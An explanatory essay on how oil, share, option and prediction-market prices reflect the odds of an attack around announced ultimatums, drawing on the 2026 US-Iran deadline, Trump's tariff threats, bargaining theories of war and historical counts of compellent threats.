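# How well financial markets anticipate geopolitical escalation around announced deadlines

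## How an ultimatum reaches a market price

On 19 February 2026 President Donald Trump gave Iran 10 to 15 days to reach an agreement on its nuclear programme, and on 28 February the United States and Israel began bombing the country. A week before the bombing, Brent crude, the international benchmark for oil, stood at $71.91 a barrel (Profit, *Oil rises, heads for weekly gain*, 2026). On Polymarket, where people trade contracts on future events, a contract paying one dollar if the United States struck Iran by the end of the month cost 20 cents (Fan, Sun and Zhao, *Whether Is Not When*, 2026).

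Governments often attach a date to a threat, and traders in oil, shares, bonds and options must decide what to pay before that date arrives. Economists use the resulting prices to try to estimate how likely investors thought an attack was. Interest in such odds extends beyond economics. Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would display Polymarket odds in *The Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using such odds to warn of security threats. Whether the odds deserve that trust depends on how a threat affects prices and on the assumptions needed to infer the odds from them.

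### The ultimatum and its endings

An ultimatum is a demand with a stated date for compliance and a stated punishment for refusal. Tim Sweijs, research director of The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, uses a narrower definition in his book on the subject, in which the punishment must be violent. The wider definition also includes threats of tariffs or sanctions.

Trump's demand fits either definition a little loosely. He said "bad things" would happen without a deal, which doesn't specify the punishment, and people disagreed about the date. The National's *Oil extends gains on US-Iran tension as Trump gives new deadline* (2026) gives the deadline as ten days. Hyerczyk (2026), in *Oil Price News*, a column for the financial site FX Empire, took the talks due in Geneva on 26 February as the likely deadline. The attack came on the ninth day, so a trader who counted on ten days was a day late.

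An ultimatum can end in four ways: the issuer uses force, the target complies, the issuer extends the deadline without carrying out the threat or getting what it demanded, or the deadline passes and nobody mentions it again. Sweijs finds compliance in almost half of his cases. His types of ultimatum include both the bluff and the conditional declaration of war, so two issuers can use much the same words with quite different intentions.

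Extensions are hard for traders to price because they settle so little. S&P Global's *FACTBOX* (2026) reports that oil fell sharply on 23 March 2026, in the fourth week of the war, when Trump postponed threatened strikes on Iranian power plants by five days. He then extended the pause again, and on 27 March Brent rose almost 3 percent to $111.01. Zawya reported the rise alongside doubts about a ceasefire. An extension lowers the price if investors had expected an attack that day, but it may not if they had hoped for a settlement.

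### Which prices move

Oil responds most directly to a threat against Iran because tankers leave the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. About 30 percent of the world's seaborne oil trade passes through the strait, according to figures in SMM's *Will Oil Prices "Skyrocket Exponentially"?* (2025). An oil future fixes a price now for delivery later, so buyers have to consider supply after the deadline. The US Energy Information Administration, in a review reprinted by Hydrocarbon Engineering, attributes Brent's rise from $61 to $72 in January and February 2026 to the growing risk of conflict.

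Shares and government bonds respond indirectly. In *The Effects of War Risk on US Financial Markets*, Rigobon and Sack tracked nine financial variables over the ten weeks before the 2003 Iraq war. When the risk of war rose, share prices, the dollar and US government bond yields fell, while oil prices rose and weaker companies had to pay more to borrow. Investors expected lower profits and moved money into government debt, which raised its price and lowered its yield. The effect can be hard to see on a given day. On 19 February 2026 the main US share indices fell only about 0.3 percent, partly because of bad news about private equity firms.

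The relationship between the odds of a political event and share prices can also reverse. *Political news and stock prices* (Amihud and Wohl, 2004) uses the price of a contract that paid if Saddam Hussein lost power in Iraq. Before the 2003 war, shares tended to fall when the contract's price rose, because the rise indicated that a costly war was more likely. Once the war had begun, shares tended to rise with the contract's price, because a higher price then indicated a quick end to the war.

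An option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy or sell something at a fixed price. The right to buy oil at $120 when oil costs $90 pays off only if something drastic happens, so its price reacts strongly to unlikely disasters. Analysts can use the prices of options at many such levels to calculate an option-implied distribution, the range of possible future prices with a probability for each. In late February 2026, traders were paying unusually high prices for protection against a jump in oil. MNI's *Oil Supported Ahead of Crucial Round 3 Talks* reported that the tilt towards options to buy was close to its highest since June.

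The event contract has the simplest link to the threat because it pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose that investors consider only two outcomes, an attack and an extension, and that risk does not bother them. They will then pay the average of the two later prices, each weighted by its chance. Write P for today's price, P_yes for the price after an attack, P_no for the price after an extension and p for the chance of an attack. Then P = p × P_yes + (1 − p) × P_no, and rearranging gives:

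p = (P − P_no) / (P_yes − P_no)

The result is an implied probability, the chance of an event calculated from a market price under stated assumptions. For an event contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, P_yes is 1 and P_no is 0, so the price equals the implied probability.

Inferring p, the probability of a strike, from the oil price takes more work. Suppose oil costs $90 today and would cost $80 after an extension and $130 after a strike (the figures are invented). The threat has added $10 of the $50 that a strike would add, so p is 0.20. If another analyst expects only $110 after a strike, the same $10 is a third of $30, and p is 0.33. The two estimates differ only because the analysts disagree about the price after a strike, which nobody has observed.

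Real guesses have been at least this far apart. Hyerczyk's column of 24 February 2026 predicted that crude would fall to the low $60s after a deal and head for $85 to $90 if the strait closed even temporarily. If those are Brent prices, and $62 and $87.50 stand in for the ranges, Brent at $71.91 implies a probability of 0.39. With the strait in effect closed, Brent ended March at $118, according to EIA's *Crude oil and petroleum product prices increased sharply*. An analyst who had guessed $118 in February would have calculated 0.18 from the same $71.91. That was only one of the prices that could have followed an attack, and the US attack on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 had caused only a temporary surge, as Fortune (2026) noted. But the worse case had no precedent, since the strait had often been threatened but had never before closed in effect, as JPMorgan's analysts pointed out in Rigzone's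 *JP Morgan Publishes First Oil Price Forecast in 2 Months*.

JPMorgan had used this conversion itself in June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran. Oil was $10 above the $66 fair value from the bank's model, and the bank interpreted this as a 17 percent chance of its worst case, up from 7 percent. Dividing $10 by 17 percent implies that the bank expected the worst case to add about $59 a barrel. Its analysts also considered the risk of a blocked strait extremely low, which is hard to reconcile with a 17 percent chance. Either their worst-case price was too low, or part of the $10 reflected something other than a forecast.

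The price of oil without an attack is also a guess. In October 2023, two days after Hamas attacked Israel, Brent rose by almost $4 to $88. In *War and asset prices*, a *Financial Times* column, Armstrong noted that oil had fallen by $11 the week before, so the rise could have been mistaken for an ordinary rebound. He concluded that markets understand wars no better than anyone else does. The conversion from price to probability supports part of his complaint, because oil can move $5 for reasons unrelated to war, and in the invented example, putting oil after an extension at $85 instead of $80 cuts p from 0.20 to 0.11.

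An ultimatum can have more than two outcomes. Suppose that compliance would lower the oil price to $70 and that investors give it a probability of 0.20. If oil is still at $90, the probability of a strike must then be 0.24, because the chance of compliance offsets part of the price increase caused by the risk of a strike. A single price is not enough to determine both probabilities.

One solution is to take the probability of war from an event contract and solve for the prices with and without war, which can't be observed directly. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, did this with the contract on Saddam Hussein, treating its price as the probability of war. Over the months before the invasion, oil rose by about $1 for each rise of ten percentage points in that probability, which implies a difference of about $10 between no war and certain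 war. At the end of their data, the probability was 75 percent and oil cost $35, so the estimated price was $27.50 without war ($35 minus three quarters of $10) and $37.50 with it ($35 plus one quarter of $10). The method requires an event contract that tracks the right event, and it assumes that each percentage point adds the same amount to the oil price all the way from 0 to 100 percent.

Option prices can also be used, after an event, to estimate how likely investors had thought it was. *What Were the Odds?* (Langer and Lemoine, 2020) uses an option that would be almost worthless unless the event happened. Its price the day before the event should be roughly the probability of the event times its price the day after, so dividing the earlier price by the later one gives the probability. If the right to buy oil at $120 cost $3 before a strike and $15 after it, investors had put the chance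 of a strike at about 20 percent. The true figure is lower if the option would have kept some value without a strike. For the Republican sweep in the 2016 US elections, the method gave 12 percent, within the range of 7 to 26 percent from betting markets and poll-based models.

Langer and Lemoine also warn against judging an event by the jump in prices on the day, which reflects only the part of the event's effect that investors had not already priced in, (1 − p) × (P_yes − P_no). In the example, a strike that investors had given a probability of 0.20 moves oil from $90 to $130. Had they given it a probability of 0.90, oil would already have cost $125, and the same strike would have raised the price by $5. A quiet market on the day of an attack may therefore mean that investors expected it.

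### The price of protection

A strike that raises oil prices and lowers share prices leaves most investors poorer, and an extra dollar is worth more to people who have just lost money. Investors will therefore pay more than the expected payout for assets that pay out after a strike, much as householders pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. This extra amount is the risk premium, and it makes the probability implied by market prices differ from the actual probability. Oil analysts often use "risk premium" for the whole gap between the market price and their estimate of fair value, which also includes the expected effect of a disruption on the price.

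Let p now be the actual chance of a strike, and let m be how much more a dollar is worth to investors after a strike than without one. The probability that the price conversion yields is then:

q = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The numerator weights the chance of a strike by the value of a dollar in that case, and the denominator makes the two weighted chances add up to one. With p = 0.20 and m = 1.5, q is 0.30 / 1.10, or about 0.27. In the oil example, this raises the price from $90 to $93.64, and the $3.64 difference is the risk premium. Conversely, a reader who calculates q = 0.20 from a price and believes that m is 1.5 would estimate the actual chance at about 0.14.

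Economists call q a risk-neutral or market-based probability, and some prefer it to p. In the Minneapolis Fed's *Optimal Outlooks*, Narayana Kocherlakota argued that policymakers should base their outlooks on q because a dollar may matter more in a recession than in an equally likely boom. In *Market-Based Probabilities*, Feldman, Heinecke and colleagues make the same case for using q to weigh present costs against future benefits. Using q is sensible when deciding how much to spend on protection, but predicting whether an attack will happen requires p, and getting p from q requires a guess at m.

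Event contracts have a distortion in the opposite direction. A buyer's money stays locked up until the contract settles, and *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) treats the price as a probability discounted for that delay and for the risk that the platform fails to pay. A contract on a near certainty can therefore trade visibly below one dollar. Fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and stale quotes also add noise, according to *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026).

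### How to score the forecasts

Even a perfectly converted probability has to be compared with what happened, and accuracy is a poor measure for this. Polymarket reported in 2025 that its prices were 90.4 percent accurate a month before the outcome, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5. But Fan and colleagues point out that 74 percent of the platform's yes-or-no markets ended in No, so prices that were always below 0.5 would still score highly.

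If 10 of 100 ultimata end in force, a forecaster who always says "no attack" is right 90 times but never warns of an attack. A second forecaster warns of an attack in 20 cases and is right in 6 of them. This forecaster misses 4 attacks and raises 14 false alarms, so is only 82 percent accurate, but is plainly more useful. Recall is the share of actual events that were preceded by a warning, here 6 out of 10. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by the event, here 6 out of 20.

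Issuing warnings more readily raises recall but usually lowers precision. The right balance depends on the user, since an embassy planning an evacuation can tolerate more false alarms than a fund that pays for insurance each time. When Fan and colleagues treated any price of at least 0.5 on a single Polymarket contract as a warning of a geopolitical event within seven days, recall was 43.5 percent and precision 24.1 percent. Such events followed only 3.9 percent of the days they examined, so an event was about six times as likely after a warning as after an average day, even though about three in four warnings were false.

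Calibration is a separate property, which measures how closely quoted probabilities match how often events happen. One in five of the events that investors put at 0.20 should occur. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that sports contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, were well calibrated in the middle of their lives but much less so as they neared expiry. Sport is very different from war, but the finding is relevant because people consult prices about an ultimatum in the last days before its deadline. A risk premium would also make prices poorly calibrated. With m at 1.5, events trading at 0.27 would happen only 20 percent of the time.

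It takes many cases to check whether prices are calibrated. An attack that follows a price of 0.20 does not show that the price was wrong, since such events should happen one time in five. If ten ultimata priced at 0.20 all pass without force, investors were not necessarily too fearful, because that would happen about one time in nine even if 0.20 had been exactly right.

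## Why theory expects the date of an attack to be hard to price

Political scientists who study why wars begin have argued that nobody, perhaps not even the two governments, can predict with much confidence which crises will end in an attack. Their argument starts from the losses that fighting causes.

### Why governments fight when a deal would be cheaper

War destroys lives and property that both sides could have kept, so there is almost always a deal that both would prefer. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to find one. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, borrowed a simple case from him. Two countries dispute something worth $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both would prefer any split that gives each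 more than $30.

Fearon's main explanation for war is that governments have private information about their strength and willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it, because a country that seems ready for war gets better terms. His other explanation is a commitment problem. A country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Fearon gave little weight to disputes over indivisible things, since the side that keeps the prize can usually compensate the other.

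Private information can lead to war. Suppose that B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, and that only B knows it. A's cost is still $20. If A demands $65, B keeps $35 by accepting and expects $50 minus its cost by fighting, so B fights if its cost is below $15, which happens 30 percent of the time. A gets $65 if B accepts and expects $30 if B fights, or $54.50 on average. A could avoid war entirely by demanding $50, but it would get only that amount. The formula in Coletta and Gartzke's *Testing War in the Error Term* (2003) also gives $65 as A's best demand, so A knowingly accepts a 30 percent chance of a war that neither side wants.

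If A's spies discover that B's cost is $10, A will demand slightly less than $60, B will accept, and there will be no war. Gartzke's core argument is that information that would let an outsider foresee the war would also lead A to change its demand and so prevent the war. The difference between crises that end in war and those that don't must therefore be something A did not know. In statistical terms, the cause of war lies in the error term, the part of the outcome that a model's variables leave unexplained. Gartzke compares this with competitive financial markets, where prices already reflect what traders know and only surprises move them.

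Traders can still tell the many pairs of countries with nothing to fight over from the few that might fight, and they can estimate the odds of war within a crisis. For example, if war would cost A $40 instead of $20, the same calculation gives a 0.10 chance of war instead of 0.30. But if ten crises each have a 0.30 chance of war, traders who know only what A knows cannot tell which ones will end in war.

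If 30% of crises of a given type end in an attack, traders who quote 0.30 in every one of them are perfectly calibrated. But if a price of 0.50 counts as a warning, their recall, the share of attacks they warned of, is zero. Poor recall is therefore weak evidence that a market has mispriced the risk of war.

Gartzke first calculated that such crises would end in war half the time, which researchers could have checked against a large sample. Coletta and Gartzke then found that the proof had left out A's own cost of war. The corrected odds depend on that cost and on the range of B's possible costs. Outsiders can measure neither well, so no particular share of wars would now confirm or refute the theory.

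The argument also depends on assumptions that can fail. Gartzke grants that someone who has seen the orders, or who knows B's real cost, can predict the war. Such a person can also trade. If leaders are consistently overconfident, a detached observer could predict war better than they do. A commitment problem can also cause war without any secret information, so such a war might be predictable. Gartzke answers that a commitment problem with no solution implies a long fight to exhaustion, which governments will usually avoid. That is less convincing for air strikes on a nuclear programme, where the attacker may hope to remove the problem in days.

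The strongest evidence against Gartzke would be a record of prices that, weeks ahead, separated crises that ended in war from those that didn't, with prices around 0.90 for the first group and 0.10 for the second, for example. A few correct forecasts in famous cases would be much weaker evidence, because some prices will be right by luck.

### Whether an ultimatum raises the risk

Fey and Kenkel (2019) argue in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that a public deadline should make no difference to the probability of war among the crises we observe. Earlier scholars expected a deadline to make war more likely, since it leaves both sides less room to manoeuvre.

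The argument applies to any bargaining procedure, however many offers and counteroffers it allows. In equilibrium, neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, so every version of B that settles must get the same terms. Otherwise a B with worse terms could copy the behaviour of a B with better ones. The versions of B for which war is costly therefore all accept one deal, and the rest fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer produces the same pattern. In the example, every B with a cost above $15 accepts $35 and every other B fights. So for any equilibrium outcome, some take-it-or-leave-it offer has the same terms and the same risk of war.

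The risk of war can still differ between bargaining procedures. If both countries name their demands at the same moment, for instance, the risk can be higher or lower than under A's best ultimatum. Fey and Kenkel's argument also requires that A can do no better than its best ultimatum. A country that can choose how to bargain will therefore issue that ultimatum or choose another procedure that leads to the same result. Crises with and without ultimata should then end in war about equally often.

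They tested this on 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, leaving out those between countries already at war. They counted only ultimata that threatened force. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13 percent) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14 percent). After controlling for factors such as the involvement of major powers and the distance between the countries, they again found no significant difference.

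The data are too thin to show that ultimata have no effect on the odds of war. Fey and Kenkel's regression estimate, with its margin of error, is compatible with anything from a 78 percent cut in those odds to a 30 percent increase. Their measure also covers only full-scale war, so a limited air strike, which could move the oil price or settle an event contract, may be among the 54 ultimatum crises they counted as having no war. They also counted an ultimatum by anyone involved, so Munich in 1938 is on their list because of a Soviet demand on Poland.

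The theory also does not imply that a government could add an ultimatum to any dispute at no risk, because it compares governments that chose their approach freely. Announcing a deadline may reveal that a dispute is serious, which is a good reason for a trader to raise their odds of an attack. If everyone already knew the dispute was serious, the deadline adds little information.

A harder problem for Fey and Kenkel's model is that it does not allow for extensions. When delay is harmful, a government that is going to fight does better to fight at once, and if nobody is going to fight later, there is no reason to delay a settlement. Bargaining should therefore end with the opening offer. But crises with ultimata lasted 134 days on average, compared with 168 for the others. Some of those days came before the ultimatum, but it is still hard to call such endings immediate. Fey and Kenkel acknowledge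 that delay can occur if waiting does little harm or if new information arrives. Both are plausible when the government that issued the ultimatum can keep its forces in place and watch how the target responds.

They also leave out surprise attacks, because their method works only if the value of war doesn't depend on who strikes first or when. This matters for pricing a date because an attacker that gains from surprise has a reason to avoid any day that others consider likely, including the deadline itself. The bombing of Iran, which began before Trump's deadline expired, fits this pattern.

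### Why one date deserves a lower price than the threat

Extensions can be put back in with a simple model. Suppose that at each deadline the issuer uses force with probability 0.1, the target complies with probability 0.2, and the issuer extends with probability 0.7. After an extension the same odds apply at the next date. (The numbers are invented.)

| Deadline | Chance of reaching it | Chance of force on that date | Chance of force by that date |
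|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Fourth | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Suppose each deadline ends in force with probability 0.1, in compliance with probability 0.2, and otherwise in an extension. Extensions only postpone the outcome, so if the process runs on, it must end in force or compliance. The chance that it eventually ends in force is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or about 0.33. The overall threat is serious, but a contract that pays $1 if force is used at the next deadline is never worth more than 10 cents.

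A contract that pays if force comes by the fourth deadline should start at 25 cents and fall to 22 cents after the first extension, because only three chances remain. By the eve of the fourth deadline it should cost 10 cents, even though the dispute is no safer. A fall in the quoted odds may therefore reflect only the passing of time.

Oil prices can also seem inconsistent with event contracts when both are priced correctly. In the earlier example, oil costs $80 without a strike and $130 after one. If only the next deadline mattered, oil would cost $85. A future for delivery after many possible deadlines should cost nearly $97, because a strike at any of them would affect it. An analyst who took $97 as a forecast for the next deadline would calculate a probability of about 0.33, more than three times the correct figure of 0.10.

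In the model, someone who bets against force at each date wins nine times in ten, and a threat survives three deadlines in a row about a third of the time. Three extensions are therefore weak evidence that the issuer is bluffing, though people can easily mistake them for strong evidence.

If issuers differ, however, an extension is some evidence that force is less likely at the next date. Suppose half of all issuers are bluffers who never use force and half use it with probability 0.2 at each date, while compliance stays at 0.2 for both. The chance of force at the first deadline is still 0.10. But bluffers extend more often, so each extension makes it more likely that the issuer is a bluffer, and the chance of force at the next date drops to 0.086, then 0.072, then 0.059. At the outset, the chance that force is ever used is 0.25, lower than if every issuer used force with probability 0.10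 at each date.

The odds could also rise from one deadline to the next. An issuer may use the extra time to move aircraft into position, or may find each further retreat more embarrassing than the last. A target that sees the extensions as weakness may also become less willing to comply. To tell whether the odds rise or fall, a researcher would need to compare how often force came at the first, second and third dates across many chains of deadlines. Even a falling rate could mean either that individual issuers become less willing to attack, or only that the determined ones have already attacked and left the bluffers in the sample.

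The model's weakest assumption is that the issuer attacks only on the deadlines. If the issuer can also attack between deadlines, a contract for the exact date is worth even less, and a contract covering the whole period is worth more.

### When the leader watches the price

The price can change the outcome it forecasts if the leader reacts to it, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. Trump has repeatedly retreated from tariff threats that sent markets down (Fortune, 2025), and his extension of the Iran deadline on 26 March 2026 followed a fall in shares. Investors who expect a retreat will sell less when the next threat comes, so the smaller fall in prices will be a poorer measure of how harmful the threat is.

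Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, analyzed this problem for company boards and bank supervisors. A board that sees a moderate share price cannot tell whether the chief executive is adequate or so bad that investors already expect a dismissal. The price reflects both the quality of the company and investors' forecast of the board's decision.

Suppose a share index stands at 100 and a leader threatens an action that would lower it. The leader would go ahead if the loss were under 10 points and postpone if it were larger. Postponing would halve the loss. Investors know how large the full loss would be, but the leader does not. If it would be 6 points, investors expect the leader to go ahead, and the index falls to 94. If it would be 12 points, they expect a postponement, and the index also falls to 94. The leader would want to act differently in the two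 cases but sees the same price in both.

Whether this matters depends on what else the leader knows. With these numbers, the two possible losses behind any one price are at least 5 points apart. If advisers can estimate the loss to within 2.5 points, the leader can combine their estimate with the price and choose correctly, but with less accurate advice this is not always possible. Bond and colleagues found that somewhat accurate advice can also lead to a stable pattern of too many interventions, which here would mean postponing threats that the leader would rather have carried out.

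If the leader has no advice, there is no consistent set of prices. If two different threats led to the same price, the leader would treat them alike, so investors would value them differently. If every threat led to its own price, the leader would know the true loss and act on it, and investors would then set the same price for a loss of 6 and a loss of 12. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trading. Such a breakdown should be rare around a threat of war, since governments have their own economists.

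Some evidence supports the basic effect. Bond and colleagues cite research on weak American banks whose debt rose in price, instead of falling, after examiners gave them unexpectedly poor ratings. Investors apparently expected the supervisors to step in.

They suggest a prediction market on the decision itself. In the example, a contract that pays if the leader postpones would trade near zero when the threat would cost 6 points and near one dollar when it would cost 12, so its price would distinguish the two cases. This requires a decision that outsiders can verify. Strikes and formal extensions usually qualify, but a deadline that lapses without an announcement may not.

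Prices may also contain less information. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, argue that speculators have less reason to trade on what they know if the government learns from the price. A speculator who discovers that carrying out a threat would be disastrous may sell shares. If the fall in price persuades the leader to extend the deadline, the shares recover and the speculator loses money.

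The opposite danger is that calm markets make a threat easier to carry out. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 the consultancy Capital Economics warned of a "dangerous circularity" in the market's muted response to new tariffs. The firm argued that falls in shares and government bonds had forced Trump to shelve his April tariffs, and that without such pressure he might go through with the new ones. When he again threatened tariffs during his dispute with Europe over Greenland, The Wealth Advisor carried a similar argument that if investors assume he will retreat, markets will not fall far enough to make him do so.

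Suppose that the leader extends the deadline if the index falls by more than 5 points, uses force if it falls by less, and might do either if it falls by exactly 5. Suppose also that force would lower the index by 20 points. If investors are certain of an extension, the index doesn't move and the leader uses force. If they are certain of force, the index falls by 20 points and the leader extends. Investors are wrong in both cases. The only stable belief is a 0.25 probability of force, which lowers the index by exactly 5 points. If force would lower the index by only 10 points, the stable probability is 0.50, and the index again falls by 5. The same fall is therefore consistent with different probabilities of force and different amounts of damage.

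This result relies on a precise trigger that investors know, and no real leader has one. The result is also more plausible for tariffs than for war. A president can suspend a tariff within days but cannot undo a bombing raid. Delaying an attack also costs money if a fleet has to stay in place for another month. Leaders may also have military reasons to attack that outweigh any fall in share prices.

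Testing for feedback is difficult because prices both affect a leader's decision and reflect it. Bond and colleagues warn that a simple comparison of prices and interventions can show only a weak relationship even when leaders are paying close attention to prices. A better test would look at what happens when a leader carries out a threat. If investors had expected an extension, shares should fall sharply that day. The fall when a threat is announced should also shrink over a series of similar threats that ended in retreat. A large fall late in such a series would count against the idea that investors had stopped taking the threats seriously, and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, lost 2.1 percent in one day over Greenland, nine months after Trump had backed down on his April tariffs.

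## How often threats are carried out and deadlines extended

Theory gives no figure for how often deadlines end in force, so traders have to estimate it from past cases. Political scientists have compiled several lists of military threats, and journalists have recently done the same for tariff threats. The rates from these lists differ widely, mostly because the compilers counted different things.

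### Military threats since 1918

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened to use force if it refused. The list excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to send troops into North Korea, because no American troops had yet crossed the border. It also excludes threats between countries already at war and threats against rebel groups. It includes bluffs and threats by leaders who meant to attack whatever the answer, because nobody could be sure at the time which threats these were.

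The target complied in full in 87 of the 210 cases, or 41 percent. In the other 123, some targets gave up part of what the issuer wanted, some issuers attacked and some issuers did nothing, so the remaining 59 percent is not the share of threats that issuers carried out. Sechser recorded the use of force separately, but the article reports totals only for compliance.

Threats are not always carried out when the target refuses to comply. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out. Iran refused to release the hostages it took from the US embassy in 1979 and freed them only in 1981, after the American threat of force had faded. Sechser counts neither case as compliance, but a contract on an American attack would have paid out only in the Iraqi one.

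Compliance also depended on who was threatening whom. Nuclear-armed states that threatened states without nuclear weapons obtained full compliance in only 6 of 33 cases (18 percent), compared with 46 percent in the other cases. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 9 to 34 percent (a 95 percent interval, like the other ranges below). States that outspent their target on armed forces also succeeded less often than those that didn't, at 36 percent compared with 60 percent. Sechser's explanation is that giving in to a powerful country does more damage to the target's reputation. Another explanation, from the bargaining model, is that a country with less to lose from war demands more and so is refused more often. Under either explanation, 41 percent is probably too high a starting estimate of compliance when the United States threatens Iran.

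The target complied in 81 of 162 cases when the issuer mobilised troops or staged manoeuvres, and in 6 of 48 when the issuer did neither. A trader who sees warships moving should therefore probably raise the odds of compliance as well as the odds of an attack. The comparison doesn't prove that mobilising causes compliance, since governments are more likely to mobilise over demands they care about. Some targets also resist despite a mobilisation. In spring 2025 the United States moved B-2 bombers within range of Iran, a move that a senior official linked to Trump's ultimatum, according to GZERO Media's *Will Trump’s Iran strategy actually prevent war?* Iran still offered only indirect talks.

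The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) covers more than 100 occasions between 1991 and 2018 when the United States used its armed forces, short of war, to influence another government. Here too, moving forces in from outside the region raised the chance of success. Vague demands lowered it, as did economic sanctions imposed before or after the military pressure. Overall, the United States failed as often as it succeeded. That is a much higher success rate than 6 in 33, but the Stimson cases include attempts to deter actions a government might never have taken, and those attempts are easier to count as successes.

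Most of Sechser's cases are old. Twenty-five fall in 1920–24, when the new states of Eastern Europe were arguing over borders, and the five years with the most cases were 1935–39, when Germany and Japan were expanding. Japan issued the most threats, many of them against China. Repeated threats by one country against another are not independent, so the 210 cases carry less information than 210 independent ones would.

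### Ultimata with a date

Few of the threats Sechser studied had an explicit deadline, because leaders usually prefer to keep their options open. Sweijs included only threats that had one. He collected 87 ultimata issued between 1920 and 2020, according to HCSS's *The Use and Utility of Ultimata in Coercive Diplomacy*, a summary of his book. He sorts them into dictates, conditional declarations of war, bluffs and brinkmanship ultimata, in which the issuer risks catastrophe to make the other side yield.

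Sweijs's compliance rate of almost half is a few percentage points above Sechser's 41 percent. The gap is weak evidence that deadlines increase compliance, because samples of this size could produce it by chance and the two lists use different rules to select cases from much the same decades.

Sweijs said in a 2017 interview with the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, republished by HCSS, that targets at first refused half of the 86 ultimata he had studied by then. The issuers then turned to coercive measures or force, and overall, issuers eventually got their way in nine cases out of ten. On these figures, about half of the ultimata succeeded by threat alone, and another four in ten succeeded after coercive measures or force.

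Sweijs's figures suggest that force followed at most about half of all ultimata, since coercive measures can stop well short of violence. Taken literally, they also mean that issuers carried out nearly every threat that a target defied, but one of his four types of ultimatum is the bluff. Whether an ultimatum succeeded is also a poor guide to whether the issuer used force. In the 1940s the Netherlands issued several ultimata to the Indonesian independence movement and backed them with military action, but foreign pressure still made it give up the colony.

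Fey and Kenkel's figure of 13 percent is much lower than Sweijs's figure of half because it covers only full-scale war. If limited air strikes count as force, the true share lies between the two, and the gap is wide enough to affect how traders price a contract on a strike.

Fey and Kenkel may also have missed some ultimata, because they identified them from the short case histories in a database of international crises. Sechser compared the same database with his own list and found that the histories often omit threats that governments had made. Some of the 344 crises that Fey and Kenkel classified as having no ultimatum may therefore have had one, which would obscure any difference between crises with and without ultimata. The database also leaves out disputes that never looked likely to end in fighting. A threat that the target obeyed at once, or that everyone ignored, may not appear in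 it, so the rate of war among all ultimata could be below 13 percent.

### Tariff threats and the deadlines of 2025

Tariff threats are easy to make and postpone, and they are often not carried out. Bloomberg's economists counted 49 tariff threats and new trade investigations from Trump's election in November 2024 to late January 2026 (Bloomberg 2026). Trump had followed through on about a quarter. He had either withdrawn another 43 percent, sometimes after declaring victory, or not yet imposed them. The remaining third or so fell in between, for example because an investigation was under way.

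If "about a quarter" means 12 of the 49, the underlying rate could be from 15 to 38 percent. The share of threats carried out could also rise with time, since Trump may still impose some of the tariffs that were pending in January. The economists also noticed that Trump tended to back away from his most attention-grabbing threats, the ones that would have raised the average US tariff sharply or endangered the trade truce with China. A trader who applied the one-in-four rate to a very large tariff would therefore probably overestimate the chance of it being imposed, and these are the threats that would move prices most.

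Bloomberg's count doesn't measure whether Trump acted on the day he named. *(In)effective Immediately*, a late April 2026 analysis by the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, covers 29 posts in which Trump, since returning to office, announced that a policy would start at once or on a stated date. Nine happened as announced, or 31 percent, with a range of 17 to 49 percent. Some of the others happened late. In November 2025 Trump ended protection from deportation for Somalis "effective immediately", but his government signed the order in January, to take effect in March. An event contract that expires in December would settle the same way whether the policy took effect in March or never.

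Confirmation by officials was also a weak sign that a threat would be carried out. In February 2026 Trump announced that he would immediately raise a new global tariff from 10 percent to 15 percent. Nearly two weeks later his treasury secretary said the increase would come that week, and later in March a trade adviser said it was "in process". At the end of April the tariff was still 10 percent.

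On 2 April 2025, Trump announced import taxes on almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them from 9 April. The S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent on 3 April and 6.0 percent on 4 April. On 9 April, hours after the higher rates took effect, he suspended them for 90 days for all countries except China. The index rose 9.5 percent that day, its largest one-day gain since 2008.

The tariff suspension was due to end on 9 July. Two days earlier Trump moved the date to 1 August, and the index fell 0.8 percent. He then posted that "no extensions will be granted". On 31 July he signed an order that started the new rates on 7 August, six days after the deadline he had said he would not extend. The index fell 1.6 percent on 1 August, though weak US jobs data came out the same morning. The index barely moved when the tariffs took effect.

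The calm in August is weak evidence that investors had stopped taking the tariff threats seriously, because they had known the rates for a week and some were much lower than those that had caused the April crash. Japan's, for instance, had fallen from 24 percent to 15 percent. The threat was carried out in a milder form after three extensions, so it fits poorly in any tally that allows only "carried out" or "not carried out".

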